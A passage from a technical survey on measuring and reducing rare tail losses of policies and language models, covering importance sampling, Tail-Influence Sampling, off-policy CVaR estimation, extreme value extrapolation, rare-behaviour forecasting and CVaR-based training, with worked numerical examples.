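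With this number of prompts, Eshra and colleagues estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, reaches 20,000 tokens on about one in 3,000 prompts (0.03%). The same number of plain prompts would have produced about one such response. They estimated a rate of 1.3% for GPT-5.4. For ten open-weight models given the same prompt distribution, the estimates ranged from 0.13% to 100%.

These estimates depend heavily on how the prompts are generated. For one Nemotron model, the estimate fell from 54.5% to 0.93% when a different language model supplied the tokens. Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities can be used to compare models under the same conditions, but not to tell how often users would see such failures. They also compared their method with plain sampling in four configurations. In each one, their method's average over five repetitions fell within the 95% interval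 from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that this comparison covered.

### Searching for failures

An adaptive search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. For example, an optimiser might vary the lighting, the floor and the position of a parcel to make the robot's loss as large as possible. Automated red teaming does the same with prompts for language models. Such a search can find failures quickly, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in use. If it finds 50 failures in 1,000 tests, the failure rate in use could be 5% or one in a billion, because the tests were chosen to produce failures, with no record of how likely each situation was.

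The examples can still help an evaluator construct a changed distribution. The cross-entropy method starts with a family of distributions, such as all mixtures of wet and dry floors, and chooses the member closest to the distribution of the failures found so far, after weighting them back to their original probabilities. The evaluator then samples new runs from the chosen distribution and weights them in the same way to estimate the probability of failure.

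### Tail-Influence Sampling

Some simulators let the evaluator put the robot in any state, have it take a chosen action and observe only the next step. Tail-Influence Sampling (TIS), a method from Bourigault and colleagues, divides a budget of $N$ such queries among the state-action pairs. For each pair, the evaluator uses the results to estimate how likely each immediate outcome and next state are. The evaluator then works backwards from the last step to calculate the distribution of the total loss and its CVaR.

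Equal shares waste queries on pairs that hardly affect the tail. Shares based on how often the policy visits each pair favour common situations, even if their outcomes are predictable. TIS instead calculates how much one observation of a pair would change the CVaR estimate. The standard deviation of this effect, $\sigma_g$ for pair $g$, is large if the outcomes vary and the variation changes how bad the worst runs are. The same pair can occur at several steps of a run, so TIS adds up its effects at all steps before taking the standard deviation. With $n_g$ queries to pair $g$, the variance of the CVaR estimate is approximately

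$$\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}.$$

This sum is smallest when each $n_g$ is proportional to $\sigma_g$, a rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. For two pairs with $\sigma_g$ of 1 and 3 and 100 queries in total, an equal split gives a variance of $1/50 + 9/50 = 0.20$. The proportional split of 25 and 75 queries reduces it to 0.16.

Since $\sigma_g$ is unknown at first, TIS proceeds in three steps:

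1. A pilot queries all pairs equally often and yields estimates $\hat\sigma_g$.
2. With $G$ pairs in total, each receives the share $(1-\lambda)\,\hat\sigma_g / \sum_j \hat\sigma_j + \lambda/G$ of the main budget. The second term guarantees every pair some queries.
3. The final CVaR estimate uses only the new observations and discards the pilot.

In the experiments, $\lambda$ was $N^{-1/4}$ and the pilot grew roughly as $N^{2/3}$, so both took up a smaller share of the budget as it grew. Bourigault and colleagues prove that the error then approaches that of the best possible allocation, even counting the pilot's samples. The proof assumes a fixed, finite set of pairs and a tail mass at which VaR doesn't jump, so it would not cover the warehouse robot at a tail mass of exactly 6%.

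A small pilot can easily miss a rare outcome. For example, 40 queries have a 67% chance of missing an outcome that has a 1% probability. TIS may then give the pair very few further queries because it looks harmless. The anchored version of TIS protects against this by averaging the shares from TIS with shares based on how often the policy visits each pair. Every pair gets at least half the queries that either method would have given it, so the variance is at most twice that of the better method. Anchoring doesn't help if both methods give the same pair too few queries.

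The main test in a simulated environment was CliffWalking, where a policy crosses a grid of 4 by 12 squares next to a cliff. The ground is slippery, so each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. A fall costs 100 and sends the policy back to the start. With 20 steps per run, a tail mass of 10% and an average of 400 queries for each of 149 pairs, TIS had the following mean squared error compared with other ways to spend the same budget:

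| Alternative | Reduction in mean squared error with TIS |
|---|---|
| Complete runs | 76% |
| Shares based on visits | 41% |
| Shares chosen to estimate the mean loss | 18% |

Equal shares were more than 100 times worse than TIS. With only 50 queries per pair, TIS had no clear advantage over shares chosen for the mean, because the pilot was too small.

The language-model tests show why the anchor is necessary. In one test, a model answered 50 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and then reviewed each answer up to five times. A state consisted of the latest answer and the model's stated confidence, so the evaluator could query any review step directly. For two of the six models, plain TIS had 1.4 and 1.8 times the squared error of equal shares. Anchored TIS had 6% to 9% of the equal-shares error for all six models and was the most accurate practical method for five.

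A second test used numerical questions about financial reports from the FinQA dataset. At 100 to 200 queries per prompt, anchored TIS had about 10% of the squared error of equal shares for Qwen3-4B, and 22% to 33% for Phi-4-mini. Plain TIS was not clearly better than equal shares in seven of eight comparisons. For Qwen3-4B, complete runs and shares based on visits did better than anchored TIS. Qwen3-4B's failures were often so rare that CVaR reduced to the mean.

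Bourigault and colleagues suggest using the pilot to detect such cases. They recommend anchored TIS if the shares that are best for CVaR differ from those that are best for the mean by a median of at least 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, they recommend mixing the shares for the mean with those based on visits. This rule chose the better method, or an equally good one, in 141 of 148 settings.

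### Logged runs of another policy

An evaluator may already have thousands of runs of an old policy and want to estimate the tail of a new one without trying it out. The old policy then serves as the changed distribution. The probability of a run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities with which the surroundings respond. The latter are the same for both policies, so they cancel:

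$$w = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The evaluator therefore needs only a record of how likely the old policy was to take each action, not a simulator. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) uses these weights to estimate the whole distribution of returns, then calculates the mean, quantiles and CVaR from it. The paper's printed CVaR formula counts the full weight of the run at the threshold. For the warehouse robot, it would give 210 instead of 208, and the error can be much larger if that run has a large weight.

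Chandak and colleagues also construct a confidence band around the weighted distribution and take the worst distribution inside it, as the unweighted methods do. In their experiments, which included a simulator of diabetes treatment, narrowing the bounds on CVaR took more data than narrowing those on the median.

The main difficulty is that the weights multiply over the steps of a run. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses them with 60% and 40%. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8, and the mean squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step. The effective sample size, roughly the number of logged runs divided by the mean squared weight, shrinks accordingly:

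| Steps per run | Mean squared weight | Effective size of 10,000 logged runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 9,600 |
| 100 | 50 | 200 |
| 200 | 2,550 | 4 |

At a tail mass of 5%, about ten of the 200 effective runs in the second row fall in the tail. Even more runs are lost if the new policy always takes the same action in a given state, because every logged run with even one different action then has a weight of zero. If the old policy agreed with the new one 95% of the time at each step, only about 59 of 10,000 runs with 100 steps would have a nonzero weight.

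*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives error bounds for the case of a single decision per run. If the estimated distribution function is off by at most $\varepsilon$ and losses lie between 0 and $b$, the CVaR estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon b/\alpha$. The bound on $\varepsilon$ depends on the largest weight and the mean squared weight. For the warehouse robot with $b = 1{,}000$, a tail mass $\alpha$ of 5% and 10,000 runs with weights of 1.2 and 0.8, the bound on $\varepsilon$ is about 0.06 at 95% confidence. The bound on the CVaR error is then about 1,250, which is more than the largest possible loss. The guarantee doesn't cover VaR, because a tiny change in the distribution can make VaR jump.

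The paper also proposes a doubly robust estimator, which starts from a model that predicts the distribution of losses for each action and uses the weighted data only to correct the model's errors. On one dataset, this estimator needed about a tenth as much data as weighting alone. On another, the model was poor, and the estimator did worse than weighting alone until the sample grew.

*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extends this estimator to runs with many steps. It also proves that, in the worst case, no method can estimate the distribution of losses with an error much below the square root of the mean squared weight divided by $n$. The small effective sample is therefore mostly a limitation of the logged data. An accurate model can help in a particular case, but the evaluator then depends on the model where data are scarce.

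### Failures that the changed distribution almost never produces

If the changed distribution produces a particular failure with probability $q$ per run, the probability that $n$ runs contain no such failure is $(1-q)^n$. For the dry-floor failures $q$ is one in a million, so 1,000 runs have a 99.9% chance of containing none. The other methods can also miss failures. A modified language model may fail in different ways from the original, the pilot in TIS may miss a rare outcome, and an old policy may never have taken the action that makes the new one dangerous. In each case the estimate is too low, and its standard error doesn't reflect the missing failures.

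A quick check is to average the weights of all runs, which should give about 1. A much lower average means the test undersampled situations that are common in the original distribution. The wet-floor test would usually pass this check, because about 12 of its 1,000 runs take place on a dry floor and each of those has a weight of 80. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, is more revealing because it is only about 12 when calculated from all the weights. An evaluator who calculated it from the failing runs alone would get about 100 and miss the problem.

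Plain runs from the original distribution are a better test. In 30,000 of them, the robot fails three times on average, while the wet-floor estimate predicts only 0.6 failures. There is a 91% chance that at least one failure happens on a dry floor. The evaluator can then calculate that failure's weight under the changed distribution, and a weight of 80 is enough to show that the estimate is unreliable. The evaluator can check failures from past incidents or an adaptive search the same way, although they don't show how common such failures are.

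If failures are too rare for this, the evaluator can compare the two methods on milder losses that occur in plain runs. Agreement on these losses is encouraging, but it may not extend to severe failures, which may have different causes. The evaluator can also repeat the estimate with a different sampling distribution. This can reveal a failure that the first distribution missed, although both may miss the same one.

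Plain runs also give an upper bound on the probability of failures that nobody thought to look for. If 30,000 independent plain runs contain no failure of a kind that the changed distribution would miss, then with 95% confidence, such failures occur in at most about 1 in 10,000 plain runs.

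## Extrapolating to losses not yet observed

Importance sampling requires some idea of what makes failures more likely. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, point out that this may not be known for a complex system. An evaluator with only a fixed sample can instead fit a curve to the large losses in the sample and extend it to larger ones. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate hundred-year floods, justifies a particular family of curves.

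### Peaks over a threshold

The peaks-over-threshold method has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold $u$ that a share $p_u$ of runs exceeds, with $p_u$ larger than the tail mass $\alpha$.
2. Subtract $u$ from every loss above it. The results are the excesses.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed excesses most probable.
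4. Calculate VaR and CVaR from the fitted distribution.

Under a generalised Pareto distribution, the chance that an excess is larger than $y$ is

$$P(C-u>y \mid C>u) = \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the size of a typical excess, and the shape $\xi$ sets how slowly the chance of larger ones falls. For positive $\xi$, the chance of an excess above $y$ eventually falls like $y^{-1/\xi}$, so a shape of 0.5 corresponds to the $1/x^2$ tail of earlier examples. A shape of 0 gives an exponential tail, and a negative shape means that losses have a maximum.

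A fraction $\alpha$ of all runs is a fraction $\alpha/p_u$ of those above the threshold. Solving for the loss that this fraction exceeds gives

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi}-1\right], \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha + \frac{\sigma+\xi(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha-u)}{1-\xi}.$$

The CVaR formula uses the fact that excesses over VaR again follow a generalised Pareto distribution, with the same shape and a scale of $\sigma+\xi(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha-u)$. The mean of this distribution is its scale divided by $1-\xi$.

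Suppose a policy's losses vary smoothly, and 50 of 1,000 test runs lose more than 100. The evaluator wants the CVaR at a tail mass of 0.1%, for which the sample CVaR would simply be the largest loss observed. With a fitted scale of 50 and a shape of 0.3, $p_u/\alpha$ is 50 and

$$\mathrm{VaR} = 100+\frac{50}{0.3}\left(50^{0.3}-1\right)\approx 472, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR} \approx 472+\frac{50+0.3\times 372}{0.7}\approx 703.$$

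Other shapes with the same threshold and scale give very different answers:

| Shape | VaR at 0.1% | CVaR at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 296 | 346 |
| 0.3 | 472 | 703 |
| 0.5 | 707 | 1,414 |
| 0.7 | 1,133 | 3,710 |
| 0.9 | 1,923 | 18,800 |
| 1 | 2,550 | infinite |

At a shape of 1, the chance of an excess above $y$ falls only about as fast as $1/y$. Losses ten times as large are then about a tenth as likely, so each tenfold range of losses adds about the same amount to the mean, which is therefore infinite. The mean is also infinite for every larger shape. If the loss has a known cap, the true CVaR is finite, and a fitted shape of 1 or more means only that the fitted curve can't hold for all larger losses.

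### The theorem and its conditions

The choice of this family rests on a theorem that Balkema and de Haan published in 1974 and Pickands in 1975. It requires that, as $n$ grows, the largest of $n$ independent losses, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution that isn't a single point. The distribution of excesses then approaches a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises towards the highest possible loss. According to Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, all common continuous distributions satisfy this condition, including the normal, exponential, lognormal and Student's t.

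The warehouse robot does not satisfy this condition, because 1% of its runs have exactly the highest possible loss. The method can extend a curve only if the losses vary in size, and with a threshold of 10, every excess here is 990.

The theorem also doesn't specify how high the threshold must be. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives the normal distribution as an example of very slow convergence. The limiting shape parameter is 0, but fits to normal data give negative values at any practical threshold. The theorem also limits only the absolute error in the probabilities, while a tail estimate needs a small relative error. In the example above, the worst 0.1% of runs make up 2% of the excesses, so an error of one percentage point could make the estimated probability of reaching the tail 50% too low or too high.

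### Why the shape is hard to estimate

Shape parameters of 0.3 and 0.5 give CVaRs that differ by a factor of two, but small samples from the two distributions look almost the same. With a scale of 50, the median excess is 39 for a shape of 0.3 and 41 for a shape of 0.5. One excess in ten is above 166 for the first and above 216 for the second. Among 50 excesses, only the largest five or so differ much between the two shapes, and those vary a lot from sample to sample.

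In large samples, the fitted shape has a standard error of about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of excesses. For a true shape of 0.3 and 50 excesses, the standard error is 0.18, so about 95% of tests would give a fitted shape between −0.06 and 0.66. With the scale held at 50, these shapes give CVaRs from about 310 to 3,000. The actual spread in CVaR is smaller because the fitted scale tends to be low when the fitted shape is high. Reducing the standard error to 0.1, half the difference between the two shapes, takes 169 excesses, or about 3,400 runs.

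Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, derive a large-sample variance for the extrapolated CVaR. For the example with a shape of 0.3, it gives a standard error of about 320 after 1,000 runs, or 46% of the true value. The saving over the sample CVaR depends on how far the evaluator extrapolates. With a threshold that 5% of runs exceed, the sample CVaR needs this many times as many runs for the same standard error:

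| Tail mass | Runs needed by sample CVaR, relative to extrapolation |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 1.8 |
| 0.01% | 5.6 |

These figures assume that the excesses follow the fitted family exactly. At a tail mass of 1%, extrapolation therefore adds an assumption for almost no gain. The case for it is stronger with heavier tails, because the sample CVaR has infinite variance when the shape parameter is 0.5 or higher.

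### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold leaves many excesses, which reduces the variance of the fit, but it includes moderate losses that may follow a different curve from the extreme ones. If they do, the fit is biased, and more runs at the same threshold don't remove the bias. A high threshold reduces this bias but leaves few excesses. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways to choose the threshold. They advise keeping at least about 20 excesses, and using a smaller share of the sample as the sample grows.

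A generalised Pareto distribution keeps its shape parameter when the threshold rises, which gives a way to check the choice of threshold. In the example, moving the threshold from 100 to 200 should leave the shape at 0.3 and raise the scale from 50 to 80. If the fitted shape keeps drifting as the threshold rises, the lower thresholds were too low.

Analysts often judge this from a plot, which isn't practical when a training program needs a new threshold at every step. *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2016) therefore proposes taking the lowest threshold above which the excesses fit adequately. In their 2019 work, Troop and colleagues applied this idea to CVaR:

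1. Take 50 candidate thresholds, starting at the level that 30% of the losses exceed and ending at the sample VaR.
2. Fit the distribution above each one, and discard the candidate if the shape is above 0.9.
3. Test each fit with the Anderson–Darling statistic, which compares the fitted and observed distributions. The resulting p-value is the chance of a fit at least this bad if the excesses really follow the fitted family.
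4. Going from the lowest threshold upwards, calculate the running average of $-\ln(1-p)$. Find the last candidate at which this average is at most 0.1, and choose the next one.

For instance, if the p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.60, the running averages are about 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.15 and 0.30, so the rule rejects the first three thresholds and selects the fourth. A threshold that passes may still be too low, because a test on a few dozen excesses detects only large departures from the fitted family.

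Troop and colleagues compared this procedure with the sample CVaR at a tail mass of 0.1%, using up to 5,000 simulated losses from three families of distributions. For most settings, extrapolation had a larger error than the sample CVaR in small samples and a smaller error in larger ones. They suggest that the small-sample error arose because early estimates of the shape sometimes came close to the limit of 0.9, where CVaR becomes very large, as the first table shows. So the method is least reliable when losses are scarce, which is also when an evaluator most wants to use it.

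Their 2021 paper estimates the bias caused by a low threshold and subtracts it. The method was tested on 15 heavy-tailed distributions, with a tail mass of 0.2% and samples of 5,000 to 50,000 losses. The corrected estimate had a smaller error than both the sample CVaR and the uncorrected extrapolation, except in a few cases with 5,000 losses. In most tests, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true CVaR about 95% of the time. But for one distribution whose tail approaches the limiting form slowly, they contained it only 73% of the time, even with 50,000 losses. Unlike the bounds for losses with a known maximum, these intervals have no coverage guarantee for a finite sample.

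### Use in training

A training program that minimises CVaR must re-estimate it after every change to the policy, usually from a modest batch of runs. Davar and colleagues use the extrapolated CVaR in a policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy's parameters in small steps. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, the program uses the sample CVaR instead.

The first test drew simulated losses from a generalised Pareto distribution, with a single policy parameter that changed the scale. Each of 500 steps used 2,000 losses at a tail mass of 0.2%, so the sample CVaR averaged only four of them. Across 50 repetitions, the program with extrapolation approached the best policy parameter faster for all three shape parameters tested (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), and its advantage grew as the shape parameter increased. This test favours extrapolation because the assumed distribution family is correct.

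A second test had no such built-in advantage. A firm has sold an option on a stock and buys other options to offset part of the risk that its exposure changes as the stock price moves. The policy sets how much of this risk to offset. Davar and colleagues simulated a million price paths for each of several settings and found that offsetting about 60% minimises the CVaR at 0.1%. Training with extrapolation came closer to this optimal percentage than training with the sample CVaR, especially when each step used 1,000 paths instead of 10,000. Neither method converged to it, because both estimates are biased in finite samples.

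This version estimates the effect of each parameter separately, so a neural network with thousands of parameters would need thousands of extra estimates per step. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) instead calculate all the effects at once by automatic differentiation, the standard technique for training networks. They fit the shape and scale from the mean and variance of the excesses, which requires a shape below 0.5. Their method therefore can't represent the heaviest tails, where the sample CVaR does worst.

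They trained networks to hedge an option on a stock with rare, large upward jumps, again at a tail mass of 0.1%. The table compares hedging losses on new price paths. The extreme paths are 3,000 from the 0.1% of cases in which the option pays out most:

| Hedging loss | Trained on sample CVaR | Trained on extrapolated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary paths, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 100,000 ordinary paths, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
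| 3,000 extreme paths, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 3,000 extreme paths, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |

The advantage on extreme paths appeared with 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 training paths. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that this advantage doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk. In a separate comparison over four training runs, they measured the CVaR at 0.1% on validation data, which both methods were meant to minimise. It fell faster with extrapolation at first, but was about the same for both methods after 20 of the 50 passes through the data. By this measure, extrapolation made training faster and steadier without clearly improving the final policy.

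### Forecasting rare answers from language models

A language model's answer is often either harmful or not, which leaves no excesses to fit. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this by giving each query a continuous score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the query elicits a certain behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if every answer so far was harmless. They assume the scores have an exponential tail, so the highest ones should lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to find the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, which is the VaR of the score at a tail mass of $1/n$.

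Suppose the line passes through $p = 0.1\%$ for one query in 100 and $p = 1\%$ for one in 1,000. Then $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, and it falls by another third with each further factor of ten. The forecast is about 4.6% for one query in 10,000 and 13% for one in 100,000.

The main experiment tested four Claude models on automatically generated requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000,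 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

They also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 queries would produce the harmful sentence, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled complete answers and searched them for a keyword, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues base their estimates on importance sampling, which avoids the need for such hand-crafted substitutes.

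Such forecasts are useful for deciding which models or topics need more testing, but many are too imprecise to show that a policy meets a strict limit. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, but attackers adapt their queries.

### A failure with a different cause

Extrapolation assumes that the losses nobody has seen come from the same mechanism as the large losses in the sample. Suppose the policy with a shape of 0.3 and a CVaR of 703 also has a software fault. It occurs in one run in 5,000, independently of everything else, and costs about 20,000. The worst 0.1% of runs then consists of one fifth software faults and four fifths ordinary large losses, which average about 757:

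$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1\%} \approx 0.2\times 20{,}000 + 0.8\times 757 \approx 4{,}600.$$

A test of 1,000 runs has an 82% chance of not including the fault. If it doesn't, the estimate will be near 703, apart from sampling error, and neither the goodness-of-fit tests nor the confidence interval will reveal a problem. The theorem does apply to this policy, but only above 20,000, and no loss in the test comes near that threshold.

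Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that extrapolation can also fail this way on real data. They applied the method of Jones and colleagues to user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the method used 250 prompts to predict the highest score among 2,050 others, only about eight times as many, and its forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. Jones and colleagues may have had fewer underestimates because all their queries on a topic were generated from a single instruction, so rare kinds of query had less influence.

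The sample CVaR also misses a fault absent from the sample. In the example it would be the largest ordinary loss, so extrapolation does not introduce this problem. Even so, the extrapolated estimate applies only to mechanisms in the sample. A better score can help with some hidden failures. If the software fault develops gradually, a measure such as response time may reveal it before it causes any loss, but a fault that gives no warning would still go undetected. Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast with data from actual use, which catches a new mechanism once its first signs appear.

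Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small part for fitting the line and a large part for checking it, and adjust the model to reduce the error. To keep the model from becoming predictable by becoming more dangerous, they allow only adjustments that lower a score. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a grid world with rare traps. On the toxic prompts, the median factor was 3.3. If a kind of input is missing from the whole training set, it can't contribute to the error, so the training can't be relied on to make it predictable. They also argue that extrapolation is safer than importance sampling when failures are severe, because it doesn't deliberately cause them.

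Clean runs limit how common an unseen fault can be, as in the previous section, but after 1,000 of them the fault's rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, the fault would fill the whole 0.1% tail and raise the CVaR to 20,000. Even after 15,000 clean runs, the rate could be 0.02%, as in the example, which would give a CVaR of 4,600.

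## Training a policy to reduce its tail losses

Ordinary training lowers a policy's mean loss but may not reduce its tail losses. If a policy fails its tail criterion, a developer can train it further with CVaR as the objective or as a constraint.

As the objective, CVaR replaces the mean, and the training program looks for the policy with the lowest CVaR. The loss must then include failure at the task, since otherwise the warehouse robot could reach a CVaR of 0 by standing still. As a constraint, CVaR must stay below a limit $d$ while the program maximises the total reward $R$ of a run, called its return. Most programs combine the two quantities with a multiplier $\lambda$ and maximise

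$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) - d\big).$$

The multiplier acts as a price on tail losses. The program raises it while CVaR is above the limit and lowers it otherwise.

A strict enough limit on the mean loss can also enforce a CVaR limit. If losses are never negative, setting $x = 0$ in the minimum formula gives $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \mathbb{E}[C]/\alpha$, so any policy with a mean loss of at most $\alpha d$ meets the CVaR limit $d$. For a limit of 25 at a tail mass of 10%, the mean would have to be at most 2.5. This is often stricter than necessary. A policy that loses exactly 10 in every run has a CVaR of 10, which meets the limit, but its mean is four times the 2.5 allowed.

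### Whole-run and per-step CVaR

The criterion so far concerns the total loss of a run. Some methods instead apply CVaR afresh at every step, which papers call iterated or dynamic CVaR. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, define it recursively. Converted to losses, the value of a state $s$ in which the policy takes action $a$ is

$$V(s) = c(s,a) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(V(s')\big),$$

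where $s'$ is the random next state.

The CVaR of the total loss and per-step CVaR can differ greatly. Suppose a run has ten steps, and each step independently has a 5% chance of adding a loss of 100. At a tail mass of 5%, the CVaR of the total loss is about 225. Per-step CVaR is 1,000 because it is calculated from the worst 5% of outcomes at every step, even though losses occur at all ten steps in only about one run in 10 trillion.

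Du and colleagues recommend per-step CVaR where some states are unacceptable, as with an unmanned helicopter that must not crash even if its controls fail at any moment. They consider whole-run CVaR suitable where bad situations are merely expensive, as in finance. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) similarly notes that whole-run CVaR may let a policy enter catastrophic states if the risk over the whole run remains acceptable.

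Per-step CVaR is also easier to optimise, because the best action depends only on the current state. But a per-step value of 1,000 is hard to interpret for someone who wants to know how bad the worst 5% of runs are. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) add that per-step CVaR can make a policy too cautious or too optimistic. If the criterion limits the loss of whole runs, training should target the same quantity.

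### A plan that reverses itself

Whole-run CVaR has a complication that the mean doesn't have. Suppose another robot picks up a parcel and damages it in 10% of runs, at a cost of 100. It then comes to a partly blocked aisle. A detour always costs 30. Pushing through costs nothing with probability 80% and 120 with probability 20%, or 24 on average. At a tail mass of 10%, the four possible plans compare as follows:

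| Parcel intact | Parcel damaged | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | Push through | 124 |
| Detour | Detour | 130 |
| Push through | Detour | 130 |
| Push through | Push through | 140 |

Under the best plan, the worst 10% of runs are exactly those with a damaged parcel. Only the average over these runs matters, so the robot should push through if the parcel is damaged.

Now suppose the robot has damaged a parcel and reaches the aisle, where its program recalculates the CVaR of the remaining loss. The detour has a CVaR of 30. Pushing through has a CVaR of 120, because it fails with probability 20% and these failures fill the whole 10% tail. The program therefore switches to the detour. A robot that always recalculates this way has a whole-run CVaR of 130 instead of 124.

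The table also shows that the robot has to remember what happened earlier. A rule based only on the aisle must choose the same action in both cases and can't do better than 130.

The standard remedy is to add the loss so far to the state. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) presents this remedy in a form due to Bäuerle and Ott (2011). The method fixes a reserve $x$, as in the minimum formula, and searches for the policy with the lowest expected excess $\mathbb{E}[(C-x)^+]$. At every step it tracks the remaining reserve $b$, which is $x$ minus the loss so far.

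With a reserve of 30, the robot reaches the aisle with $b = 30$ if the parcel is intact. The detour then causes no excess, while pushing through causes an expected excess of $0.2 \times 90 = 18$. If the parcel is damaged, $b$ is −70, and the expected excess is 100 for the detour and 94 for pushing through. The best plan for this reserve is therefore to take the detour if the parcel is intact and push through if it is damaged. The minimum formula gives this plan's CVaR as $30 + 0.1 \times 94/0.1 = 124$. The program repeats the calculation for other reserves and keeps the lowest total.

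A policy that takes the state and the remaining reserve as input can do as well as one that uses the full history of the run. Adding the reserve makes the problem larger, because the program needs a value for every combination of state and reserve.

### A popular shortcut and its flaw

In 2015, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* proposed tracking a tail mass instead of the loss so far. A tail mass always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to divide into a grid. In the worst-case form of CVaR, an opponent shifts probability towards bad next states, and each next state gets its own tail mass for the rest of the run. Many later methods adopted this decomposition.

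*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the dynamic programming decomposition of CVaR can give the wrong answer. The paper's example is converted here to losses and shifted so that none is negative. A run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the tail mass is 50%. State 2 always gives a loss of 90. In state 1, the policy chooses between a certain loss of 100 and a gamble with a 40% chance of losing 150 and a 60% chance of losing nothing.

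With the certain loss, the worst half of runs are those in state 1, so CVaR is 100. With the gamble, the worst half consists of the 20% of all runs that lose 150 and another 30% that lose 90, so CVaR is 114. The best possible CVaR is therefore 100, but the decomposition gives 96.

The error occurs because the calculation lets the action in state 1 depend on how much probability the opponent has moved there. If the opponent moves everything to state 1, the gamble is better, with a mean loss of 60. If the opponent moves less, only the worst part of the gamble counts and the certain loss is better. The opponent's best response to this switching is to put 60% on state 1, which gives 96. No policy can switch like this, because it has to choose its action before the opponent moves the probability.

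A finer grid doesn't remove the error, which is dangerous because the calculated tail loss is lower than any policy can achieve. The decomposition is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy, and Hau and colleagues point out that the error doesn't affect methods that track the loss accumulated so far. They also prove that a similar decomposition works for optimising VaR.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, construct a problem in which no single policy that takes the tail mass as an input is optimal for every starting value. They recommend training a separate policy for each tail mass of interest, rather than the single policy developers had hoped to train.

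### The CVaR policy gradient

Neural-network policies usually learn by gradient descent. Let $\theta$ be the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Training the policy to reduce CVaR requires the gradient of CVaR with respect to $\theta$, which measures how CVaR changes with a small change in each parameter.

By the minimum formula, CVaR is the lowest value of $x + \mathbb{E}[(C-x)^+]/\alpha$, and the best $x$ is VaR. A small change in $\theta$ also moves VaR slightly, but near a minimum this has almost no effect on the value. The gradient is therefore the same as if VaR were fixed:

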